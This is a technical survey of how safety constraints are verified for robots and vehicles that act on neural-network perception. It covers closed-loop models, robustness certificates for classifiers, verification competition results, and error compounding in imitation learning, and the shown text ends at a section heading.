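# Safety constraints for embodied agents that act on perception: verifying decisions and verifying classifications

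## The loop from sensing to action

An embodied agent is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car, a drone or an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. Many of these machines rely on learned perception, in which a neural network turns camera images or laser returns into descriptions such as "pedestrian, four metres ahead". A control program then steers or brakes based on those descriptions. A safety constraint on such a machine is a rule about the physical world, for example that a robot must not hit anything or that an aircraft must not leave the taxiway. The control program acts on the network's output whether or not it is correct, so guaranteeing that the rule holds requires addressing both the quality of the perception and the choice of actions.

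### Once round the loop

A delivery robot is moving down a hospital corridor, and a box stands in its way. How much danger it is in depends on its position, its speed and its distance from the box, which together make up the state. The robot has no direct access to the state. It has a camera image, the observation, which doesn't give the distance as a number. A neural network, the perception function, turns the image into a state estimate, such as "box, 3.1 metres", which may be wrong. The policy, the robot's rule for choosing actions, uses the estimate to select an action such as braking. The robot slows, and the camera takes its next image from the robot's new position. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the state and therefore the next observation.

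In symbols, the loop takes two lines:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t), w(t))

a(t) = policy(perception(o(t)))

The letter t counts decision steps. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| s(t) | state at step t | position, speed, distance to the box |
| o(t) | observation | the camera image |
| perception(o(t)) | state estimate | "box, 3.1 metres" |
| a(t) | action | brake, or keep going |
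| w(t) | disturbance | a slippery patch of floor, a worn brake |
| F | dynamics model | the mechanics that give the next position and speed |

The disturbance w covers everything that affects the next state and that the agent neither chooses nor knows in advance. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a method for keeping a system safe when someone attacks its perception, lists unknown external forces, actuator degradation (motors and brakes that no longer deliver what the command asks for) and modelling error. Modelling error is included because F only approximates the real robot's behaviour, and w has to account for the difference. If an analyst assigns probabilities to the values of w, the final result is also a probability, such as "at most a 1% chance of a collision in the next hundred steps". The analyst can instead set limits on w and require safety for every value within them. The result is then a guarantee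 of no collision for as long as w stays within those limits.

The two lines leave out where the observation comes from. It depends on the state, but also on lighting, weather and dirt on the lens. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore treat perception as a function h of the state x and an environment e. With a controller g, the loop becomes x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e))). They test a simulated cruise control that must keep its distance from the car in front. Rain and fog can make its distance estimates worse, and in one rendered scene the detector misses a vehicle altogether. Miao and colleagues use "observation" for the output of h, while Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use it for the raw sensor reading, as the table does.

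A designer does not have to split the agent into a perception function and a policy. Some researchers train systems that go from camera images to driving commands by imitation or by trial and reward. Miao and colleagues give reasons for the split. Control theory has long treated an agent as a state estimator followed by a controller, and under suitable assumptions an engineer can design the two separately and lose nothing. The split could also help with safety, because if the estimate came with reasonable error bounds, the established tools of control engineering would apply to the rest of the loop. However, neural networks for perception do not come with such bounds.

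A policy that is safe when it receives the true state can still fail when it acts on an estimate of that state. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) gives the example of a pendulum that a motor must hold within 45 degrees of upright. The controller manages this whenever it receives the true angle and speed. When a network has to estimate them from camera images, some errors are inevitable because the images are noisy, their resolution is reduced and the network's size is limited.

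### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the agent ends up in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for doing so. In the loop above, if w has a probability distribution, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that w takes a value for which F(s, a, w) equals s′.

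"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include any information from the past that would improve the prediction. For a robot near a box, the state needs speed as well as distance, because a robot one metre away at full speed has a very different future from one parked at the same distance. A single photograph does not show speed, which is why *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* feeds its network two consecutive frames of the pendulum.

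In the textbook problem, the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Safety researchers often set the reward aside, mark certain states as unsafe, and ask how likely the agent is to reach one of them within a given number of steps. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) does this for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway and can go left, right or straight on.

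An MDP assumes that the agent always knows what state it is in, even if it is unsure what its actions will do. Kaelbling and colleagues describe such an agent as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". A robot with a camera doesn't have these. In their motivating example, a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction to a robot in an office building. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in the state the agent has just reached. The agent then acts on a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, which it updates after every action and observation.

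For a camera, that observation function would have to assign a probability to every possible image in every possible state, which is a demanding requirement. Scarbro and colleagues instead keep an ordinary MDP and enlarge its states. Each state becomes a triple of the true state, the observation and the estimate, and the restrictions on the agent's actions depend only on the estimates. Their framework also defines perfect perception exactly. Perception is perfect if, for every state and every observation that state can produce, the perception function returns that state. The observation and the estimate then add nothing, and the triple reduces to the true state.

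### Testing, verification and runtime enforcement

Before anyone can check a robot, someone has to write down what counts as failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of a specification, which defines the desired behaviour. For the corridor robot, the specification might be "never touch an obstacle", which amounts to a list of unsafe states that the robot must not enter.

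Testing means running the robot or a simulation of it and watching for violations. The tester picks a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, then runs the loop's equations or the real machine. A good tester picks these deliberately, and much of the work that Corso and colleagues survey uses simulation to search for disturbances that cause failures. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that testing and simulation show correctness only for the scenarios tried, so they can reveal a bug but cannot establish that there is none. For example, a thousand runs without a violation in a dry corridor do not show that the robot is safe in a wet one.

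Verification, in the strict sense that Mitsch and colleagues call formal verification, covers all cases within a stated model. A test has to fix details, such as one version of the software with a top speed of 2 m/s, while a proof can leave the top speed as a symbol and cover every speed up to it, whatever its value. For an agent that acts on perception, the full claim, as Lin and colleagues state it, is that a system starting from a given state stays out of the failure states until a chosen time horizon, for every perception error and every disturbance the model allows. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a statement by an IEEE working group, uses "verification" more loosely for any process that determines whether a system meets its requirements, including testing.

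Runtime enforcement checks each action the policy proposes while the robot operates, and blocks or replaces any action that would break the safety rule. As *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains, this goes a step beyond runtime monitoring, which compares the system's behaviour with the specification but does not prevent violations. Neither method has to consider every possible run in advance. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), which applies several methods to a simulation of NASA's Mars rover, notes that a monitor checks only the current execution. Monitoring is therefore less thorough than an exhaustive search of the state space, but it takes little computation and can continue as a safeguard after deployment.

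Going from monitoring to enforcement is difficult. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. Detecting this fault does not determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier from now on, stop altogether, or drive only where the hazards are smaller. An enforcer therefore needs a substitute action, prepared beforehand, and some reason to think it is safe. In a shield, an enforcer that lets only safe actions through, that reason comes from calculations on a dynamics model.

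Engineers can also combine the methods. The rover team proved properties of a model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, then used monitors to check at run time whether the real system satisfied the model's assumptions.

### Every guarantee has a specification and a model behind it

That last precaution matters because a proof covers only what is in the specification and the model. Even for a requirement as simple as "does not collide", Mitsch and colleagues needed several versions. Under static safety, the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. Passive safety adds moving obstacles and requires the robot to be at a standstill if a collision happens. A robot could satisfy this and still stop in the path of a cart that has no room left to brake, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot leaves others enough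 space to stop. If the cart hit the robot, the proof of passive safety would still be valid, but it would not establish the kind of safety the hospital had in mind. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, separates the two concerns with questions from systems engineering: "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build the right system?" for validation.

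The model can also be wrong. The proofs of Mitsch and colleagues assume a minimum braking power and a maximum delay before the controller reacts. They note that without a limit on the delay the robot would not be safe, because its control program might never run. If a cleaner has just mopped the floor, the robot may brake less strongly than the model assumes. The theorem is then still true of the model but no longer applies to the robot. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic. Generous limits on w help with hazards the designers thought of, but Leahy and colleagues are more worried about the others, because designers cannot model aspects of the environment that nobody knows about.

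### A robot that has to brake

For example, a robot drives in a straight line at 2 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 2 m/s², so each second of braking reduces its speed by 2 m/s until it stops. It makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and follows that decision until the next one. Its perception function takes each camera image and outputs whether there is an obstacle and how far away it is.

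The state is the robot's speed and its true distance to the obstacle. The state estimate contains a label ("obstacle" or "clear") and an estimated distance. The robot can either keep its speed or brake. The unsafe states are those in which it has reached the obstacle. The dynamics model assumes constant speed or constant deceleration, and the simplest version has no disturbance. Mitsch and colleagues use much the same ingredients in a far more general model, where braking power and reaction delay also determine how close a robot may come to an obstacle.

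Two questions now arise about this robot, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Whether the label is right is a question about an image and a network's output, so an engineer can study it without driving the robot. Part of the question is whether the label stays the same when the image changes slightly. A network has local robustness at a given input if it assigns the same label to every input within a stated distance of that one.

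Whether the robot will stop in time depends on its speed, its brakes, the 0.1-second interval and the whole series of later images. Answering the question requires identifying the robot's safe set and its safe action set. The safe set contains the combinations of speed and distance from which the robot is still guaranteed to be able to avoid the obstacle, and the safe action set contains the actions that keep it in the safe set.

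Whether the network classifies an image correctly does not alone determine whether the robot acts safely. The network may label the obstacle correctly in an image that arrives too late for the robot to stop in time. It may also miss the obstacle from far down the corridor, then detect it in the next image while the robot still has plenty of room to stop.

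## What is proved when a classification is verified

Suppose the braking robot's network labels a camera image "obstacle". An engineer who verifies that classification usually proves local robustness at that image.

### Local robustness

Let f(x) be the scores that the network computes for an image x, one score for each label. The network outputs the label with the highest score. It is locally robust at x with radius r if the following holds:

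for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, the top label of f(x′) equals the top label of f(x)

An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between two such lists. Engineers usually measure it in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single number, so with a radius of 2/255, every colour value can change by up to 2 of its 255 steps, independently of the others. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, so within a given radius, the more one pixel changes, the less the others can.

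*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) defines the property as a relation between a set of inputs and a set of outputs: for every image within distance r, the original label must score higher than every other label. With only two labels, such as "obstacle" and "clear", this can be checked with a single number, the margin, which is the score of the original label minus the score of the other. If the margin stays above zero for every allowed image, the label cannot change.

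This question is narrower than most questions about a robot because it concerns one input and one pass through a function whose weights the engineer has in full. The engineer doesn't need to account for time or model brakes, floors or other traffic. The problem is difficult because there are so many possible images. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and if each can shift by up to 2 steps in either direction, the number of possible pictures has more than 2,000 digits. Nobody can run the network on all of them. An engineer can search for an image that changes the label, as an attacker would, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) point out in *LipNeXt* that networks which withstand current attacks may still be vulnerable to more sophisticated ones. A proof therefore has to work on the arithmetic of the function.

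### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest such proof tracks the range of each number through the network. Take a network with two inputs, x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5, and two hidden units. Each hidden unit is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, 1 − x1 + x2)

margin = h1 + h2 − 0.5

At the given input both hidden units equal 0.5, so the margin is 0.5 and the network outputs the original label.

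Now let each input vary by up to 0.1. Then x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so h1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The same steps give the same range for h2. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. This is above zero, so the arithmetic proves the label for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

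At a radius of 0.2 the same method fails. Both hidden units now range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3, which does not rule out a change of label. The label never actually changes, because the two units always sum to 1 and the true margin is always 0.5. For example, h1 reaches 0.1 only when x1 − x2 is 0.1, and at that point h2 is 0.9. The interval calculation adds the two lowest values as if they could occur together. For this network the bound is 0.5 − 4r, so interval bounds cannot verify the label once the radius r reaches 0.125.

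### Incomplete and complete verifiers

Luo and Liu call a verifier sound if it confirms a property only when the property holds, and complete if it confirms the property whenever it holds. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. At a radius of 0.2, a verifier that used only these bounds would have to return "unknown" for a label that is stable.

Linear bound propagation does better than interval bounds because it carries formulas from layer to layer instead of only ranges. At a radius of 0.2, x1 − x2 stays between 0.1 and 0.9, so neither ReLU switches to zero, h1 is x1 − x2, and h2 is 1 − x1 + x2. When the method adds them, the inputs cancel, which leaves a margin of exactly 0.5. At a radius of 0.3, x1 − x2 can fall to −0.1 or rise to 1.1, so either unit may switch to zero, and the method has to enclose a bent function between straight lines. These bounds are looser than the function itself,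 and the looseness can build up in a network with thousands of units.

Branch and bound can turn an incomplete method into a complete one. When the verifier cannot settle a problem, it splits the problem into smaller ones, bounds each, and keeps splitting those that remain unsettled. In the example at a radius of 0.2, halving the range of x1 raises the interval bound from −0.3 to −0.1 in both halves, which is still too low to verify the label. Halving the range of x2 as well gives four smaller squares, each with a bound of 0.1, so the label stays the same throughout the original square.

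An image has too many inputs for this kind of splitting to be practical. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs on small problems and the hidden units on larger networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Splitting on a hidden unit means treating "this unit is at zero" and "this unit is above zero" as separate cases. Once every unit has a fixed case, the whole network is linear, and the verifier can determine exactly whether the property holds. But the number of combinations doubles with each undecided unit, so thirty such units give more than a billion.

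There is probably no general way around this. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm stays fast on every instance as the instances grow. A VNN-COMP benchmark called SAT ReLU borrows its construction from *Reluplex*. Each of its hundred networks encodes a 3-SAT puzzle, a kind of logic puzzle that is itself NP-complete. The network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and four tools in the 2026 competition solved all hundred instances, some of which had as many as 100 variables.

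### Certificates from smoothness and from noise

A verifier can avoid case-splitting if it has a limit on how fast the margin changes. If the margin at x is m and changes by at most K per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero within a distance of m/K. K is an upper bound on the function's Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues explain that an engineer can compute such a bound by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. In the small network above, the first layer can stretch an ℓ2 distance by a factor of 2, the ReLU units don't stretch it, and the final sum can stretch it by √2. K is then about 2.83, and the certified radius is 0.5/2.83, or roughly 0.18.

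Multiplying the layers' factors takes little computation, but the resulting bound is often very loose, because it assumes that each layer stretches distances by its full factor in the same direction. Hu and colleagues therefore use orthogonal matrices, which leave distances unchanged, to make the bound tight. LipNeXt reaches 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, whereas most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. Hu and colleagues report an improvement in certified accuracy of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. If a change of that size is spread evenly over a photograph of 150,528 numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, it moves each colour value by less than one of its 255 steps.

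Randomized smoothing uses only a network's outputs, so it works with a network of any design. The engineer adds random noise to the image, runs the network on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and takes the most common label. This majority vote is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. If someone changes the original image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still mostly overlaps the old one, so a large majority for one label cannot vanish.

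Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made this exact in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability at least p > 1/2. The smoothed classifier then keeps that label within an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p) around the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32.

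The certificate is probabilistic because nobody knows p exactly. The engineer estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a lower limit that is correct with, for example, 99.9% confidence, which leaves a 0.1% risk that the limit is too high and the certificate false. The certificate also applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so the robot would have to use the vote while driving. It would then have to run the network many times on each image, with only 0.1 seconds between braking decisions.

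### What current verifiers can prove

VNN-COMP is an annual competition whose organisers run verifiers on the same questions, using cloud machines of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks the year before.

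α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without branching, settled 1,551. These totals don't show how often verification would succeed on an arbitrary network, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the networks and the radii, and some of them remove images that simple methods can handle.

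Tools now solve older verification problems faster. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units, that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. The original verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

Results on image networks vary much more. The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, although some allowed changes to only a single pixel. On two vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each, it proved 123 of 200 cases at a radius of 1/255. Size alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The traffic-sign benchmark is perhaps the most worrying for a robot or a car. Its three networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million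 parameters and label between 82% and 96% of German road signs correctly. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

Certified accuracy is more informative because it covers a whole test set. Hu and colleagues define it as the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which robustness is proved at a stated radius. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, and TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 categories. CNN-7 is a convolutional network.

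| Images | ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

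At 2/255 the better network has a certificate for about two-thirds of the images, and at 8/255 for about one-third. The networks that Kaulen trained for the larger radius also have far lower ordinary accuracy. Part of the shortfall may come from the verifier rather than the networks. At 2/255 the wide network has higher ordinary accuracy than the other network but lower certified accuracy, and the verifier ran out of time on 14% of its images. If all of those images were robust, certifying them would give the wide network the higher certified accuracy.

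Verifiers can also make mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one, yet the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner. Some errors could go unnoticed, because the organisers can usually refute a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks because no other tool found a counterexample. However, the benchmark's proposers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose an unsound verifier. A proof may also fail to hold for the deployed network, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while the network rounds its results. Rounding can change the label of an input close to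 the boundary between two labels.

### A stable label can be wrong

A proof of local robustness doesn't show that the label is correct. The definition compares the network's output at x′ with its output at x, and neither has to match what is in front of the camera. If the robot's network labels a picture of a box "clear", a verifier may well prove that it also labels every similar picture "clear".

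The small network from the interval example is an extreme case. Since h1 is at least x1 − x2 and h2 is at least 1 − x1 + x2, their sum is at least 1 for any input. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, and the network gives every input the same label. This makes it locally robust at every point and radius, but useless as a classifier.

Certified accuracy deals with part of this problem, because it counts only images that the network labels correctly according to the test set. But it is measured on test images that already have labels, and a new picture that the robot takes in the corridor comes without a correct label. Even if the robot checked each new image with a fast verifier, the result would show only that the network's label is stable.

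### Changes that the world produces

The second gap concerns the set of images that a proof covers. A ball of radius 2/255 contains every pattern of faint noise, including patterns that an attacker might add but no camera would record. The proof doesn't cover ordinary changes, such as turning off the lights in the corridor or viewing the box from half a metre to the left, because they change many pixels by far more than 2 steps.

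Researchers have responded with semantic perturbations, which are changes to the scene or the camera rather than to individual pixels. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP covers camera movement for indoor robots. Each case sets the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take as the camera moves or turns slightly, and the verifier must prove that the label stays the same for every image within those limits. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. But the movements are tiny, for example a turn of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of 0.01 mm, which the braking robot covers in five millionths of a second at 2 m/s.

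Verification can cover larger changes to an image if a second network generates the images. In a benchmark on distribution shift, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit and passes them to the classifier. The verifier treats the two networks as one and bounds the generator's inputs, so it considers a few numbers that describe the slant instead of hundreds of independent pixels. Six tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples.

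Another benchmark, cGAN, comes closer to what the braking robot needs. Its generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays within a narrow band around the true distance for all generator inputs in a small range. The two best tools proved eight of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in twelve. Such a proof shows that perception is correct, which local robustness never does, but only for images that the generator can draw. The engineer still has to establish by other means whether these images resemble what a real camera would record.

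### No specification for "pedestrian"

Both gaps arise because verification requires a specification, and for perception there usually isn't a precise one. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) give the example of a module in an autonomous vehicle that distinguishes humans from other objects. They say that writing a formal specification for such a component is "hard, perhaps even impossible" where the task resembles a Turing test, in which success is judged by humans. "Less than two metres away" is easy to define in terms of the state, but nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the picture shows a person. Such a formula could itself be used as the classifier in place of the network.

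In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki draw on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues to ask whether a pedestrian can be completely specified. They cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. But ISO 26262, the safety standard for software and electronics in cars, assumes that engineers can specify each component completely and then check it against the specification. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the methods that the standard recommends by the strength of each recommendation. By this measure, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply without a specification, even if people can interpret the component's inner workings.

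Local robustness is popular partly because it requires only that the label stay the same, which is a precise requirement even when no one can define the label. For outputs that are not labels, engineers have to add a tolerance. Luo and Liu verify networks that locate points on an object in a photograph, such as a parked aircraft. They first have to decide how far the points may jointly move before the result is too poor for the task that uses it.

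People can recognise a pedestrian without being able to define one in a formula, but Salay and Czarnecki reject using a training set of human-labelled pictures as the specification instead. A specification applies to every possible input, whereas a training set is a finite sample that may not be representative. It may also contain few of the rare situations that matter most for safety, and road conditions can change after it is collected.

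Their objection is strong, but robustness proofs weaken it a little. Each certificate extends a human label from one picture to an infinite set of pictures. Semantic perturbations, such as dimmer light or a turned camera, extend the label further, because a person is still a person after those changes. Together, the certificates give a partial specification of which pictures show a pedestrian: the labeled pictures and every picture that differs from one of them in the listed ways. This specification doesn't cover pedestrians who look unlike anyone in the data, or kinds of change that the engineers didn't list.

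Seshia and colleagues suggest that engineers specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves, and use an approximate specification of the perception component when they test it. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a testing toolkit built on this principle. In one simulation, a car was supposed to change lanes to avoid a broken-down car behind some traffic cones when a neural network estimated that the cones were less than 15 metres away. The toolkit varied features of the scene, such as the positions of the objects and the colour of the broken-down car, and searched for violations of a rule about distance. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car was orange, so the moving car started changing lanes too late and crashed into it.

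## Why a decision is harder to verify than a label

The rule that the car broke in that simulation was about distance, and it did not mention labels at all. The same kind of rule for the braking robot reads:

for every starting state s(0) in a stated set, every sequence of disturbances w(0), w(1), … within stated limits, and every step t up to a horizon T, s(t) is not an unsafe state

Local robustness, the property verified for labels, requires only that the network's top label stay the same for every image within a distance r of a given image.

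Both properties cover infinitely many cases, but the label property concerns a single pass through the network. In the decision property, s(t) is the result of running the loop t times. At ten decisions a second, a 30-second run contains 300 passes through the network, and between consecutive passes the floor, the brakes and the camera affect the network's next input.

The case for calling the decision property harder rests on five premises, and each of them is open to objection.

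### An action has no label of its own

The correct label for a picture of a box doesn't depend on what the robot does next, but whether it is safe to "keep going" does. Far from the box, keeping going is harmless if the robot brakes later, but it is the first step towards a collision if the robot never brakes. Braking is the right action in front of a box, but it may be the wrong one if a loaded cart is close behind.

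The expected total cost of taking action a in state s depends on the policy π that the agent follows from then on, so researchers usually write it as Q^π(s, a).

An engineer can remove this dependence by asking whether at least one later course of action would keep the robot safe. "Keep going" then has a yes-or-no answer in each state, and the safe action set is the list of actions for which the answer is yes. Shields depend on this method. Someone still has to calculate the answers from a dynamics model, looking ahead over all the later steps. The answers also apply to the robot's true state, but the robot has only an estimate of that state.

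### Each action changes the next input

Unlike a classifier's errors, which don't affect which test image comes next, a policy's errors affect its later inputs. The best-studied example is imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the network trains on the recordings as if they were labelled pictures. If it then steers slightly wrong, it reaches a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy.

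Ross and Bagnell put a number on this in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy π disagrees with the expert π* in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Over T steps the total cost J then satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

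*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives a bound on the expected total loss of a policy that errs with probability ε at each of T steps. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the policy never recovers and incurs the maximum loss of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Weighting these losses by their probabilities and summing over all t gives at most T²ε, and never more than T.

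In a 300-step run with a disagreement rate of one in 10,000, a policy whose mistakes did not affect its later inputs would average 0.03 mistakes. The worst-case sum is about 4.5, or 150 times as many, and the bound is 9.

Ross and Bagnell's bound is tight, so in some problems the cost grows with the square of the horizon T. But Ross and colleagues show when it grows more slowly. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy's error rate is ε in the states it visits, the extra cost is at most uTε, which is linear in T as long as u stays small. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims for this linear growth by letting the learner act, asking the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and retraining on the enlarged data.

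Part of the quadratic growth came from the method of training and analysis. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) trains the policy with the logarithmic loss, which is larger when the policy gives less probability to the expert's action, and bounds the error over a whole run instead of step by step. With n demonstrations, a finite set Π of candidate policies and a total reward between 0 and R, the shortfall against the expert is at most of the order of R·log|Π|/n. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the horizon T and the bound grows linearly with T. If the reward is 1 for a run without a collision and 0 otherwise, R = 1 and the horizon drops out of the bound.

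That would be very good for safety, but it requires a deterministic expert, policies that share parameters across time steps, and a Π that contains the expert's policy. Growth becomes quadratic again if the learner fits a separate policy for each step or, in the worst case, if the expert acts partly at random.

Robots pose a further problem because steering angles and braking forces are continuous. A learner can pick the expert's exact move in a board game, but it will almost never match a steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the earlier results require a kind of accuracy that is unattainable with continuous actions. They construct systems that look easy to control, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In these systems,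 any smooth, deterministic imitator can still end up with an error that exceeds its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

In outline, the learner in the proof is in one of two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and expert, and has too little data to tell which. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds but would imitate either expert poorly. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one such system, sending no commands gave larger errors at first than every learned policy they tried, but smaller errors later.

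The proof does not rule out policies that are not smooth, use more than the current state, or have randomness that varies strongly with the state. Behaviour cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. These worst cases are constructed, and ordinary tasks can be much easier. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and found no growth with the horizon.

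Two common practices in robotics seem to limit the growth of errors. In action chunking, the policy outputs a short sequence of actions, and the robot carries them out before consulting the policy again. The other practice is to add noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations, so that the recordings include recoveries. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunking prevents exponential error growth if the system is stable without feedback from the policy, and that noise can prevent it in some systems that lack this stability. Researchers still disagree about why chunking works. Zhang and colleagues credit stability, while *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit to the use of earlier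 observations, which contain less accumulated error.

All of these bounds concern average cost relative to an expert, so they don't limit the cost of every run. They also give an incomplete picture of a closed loop, where feedback can correct errors as well as compound them. If the robot misses the box in one image, it gets another image 0.1 seconds later from slightly closer. The quantity u is small where the robot can recover from an error, but can be as large as the length of the remaining run where it cannot.

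### One error in a hundred frames

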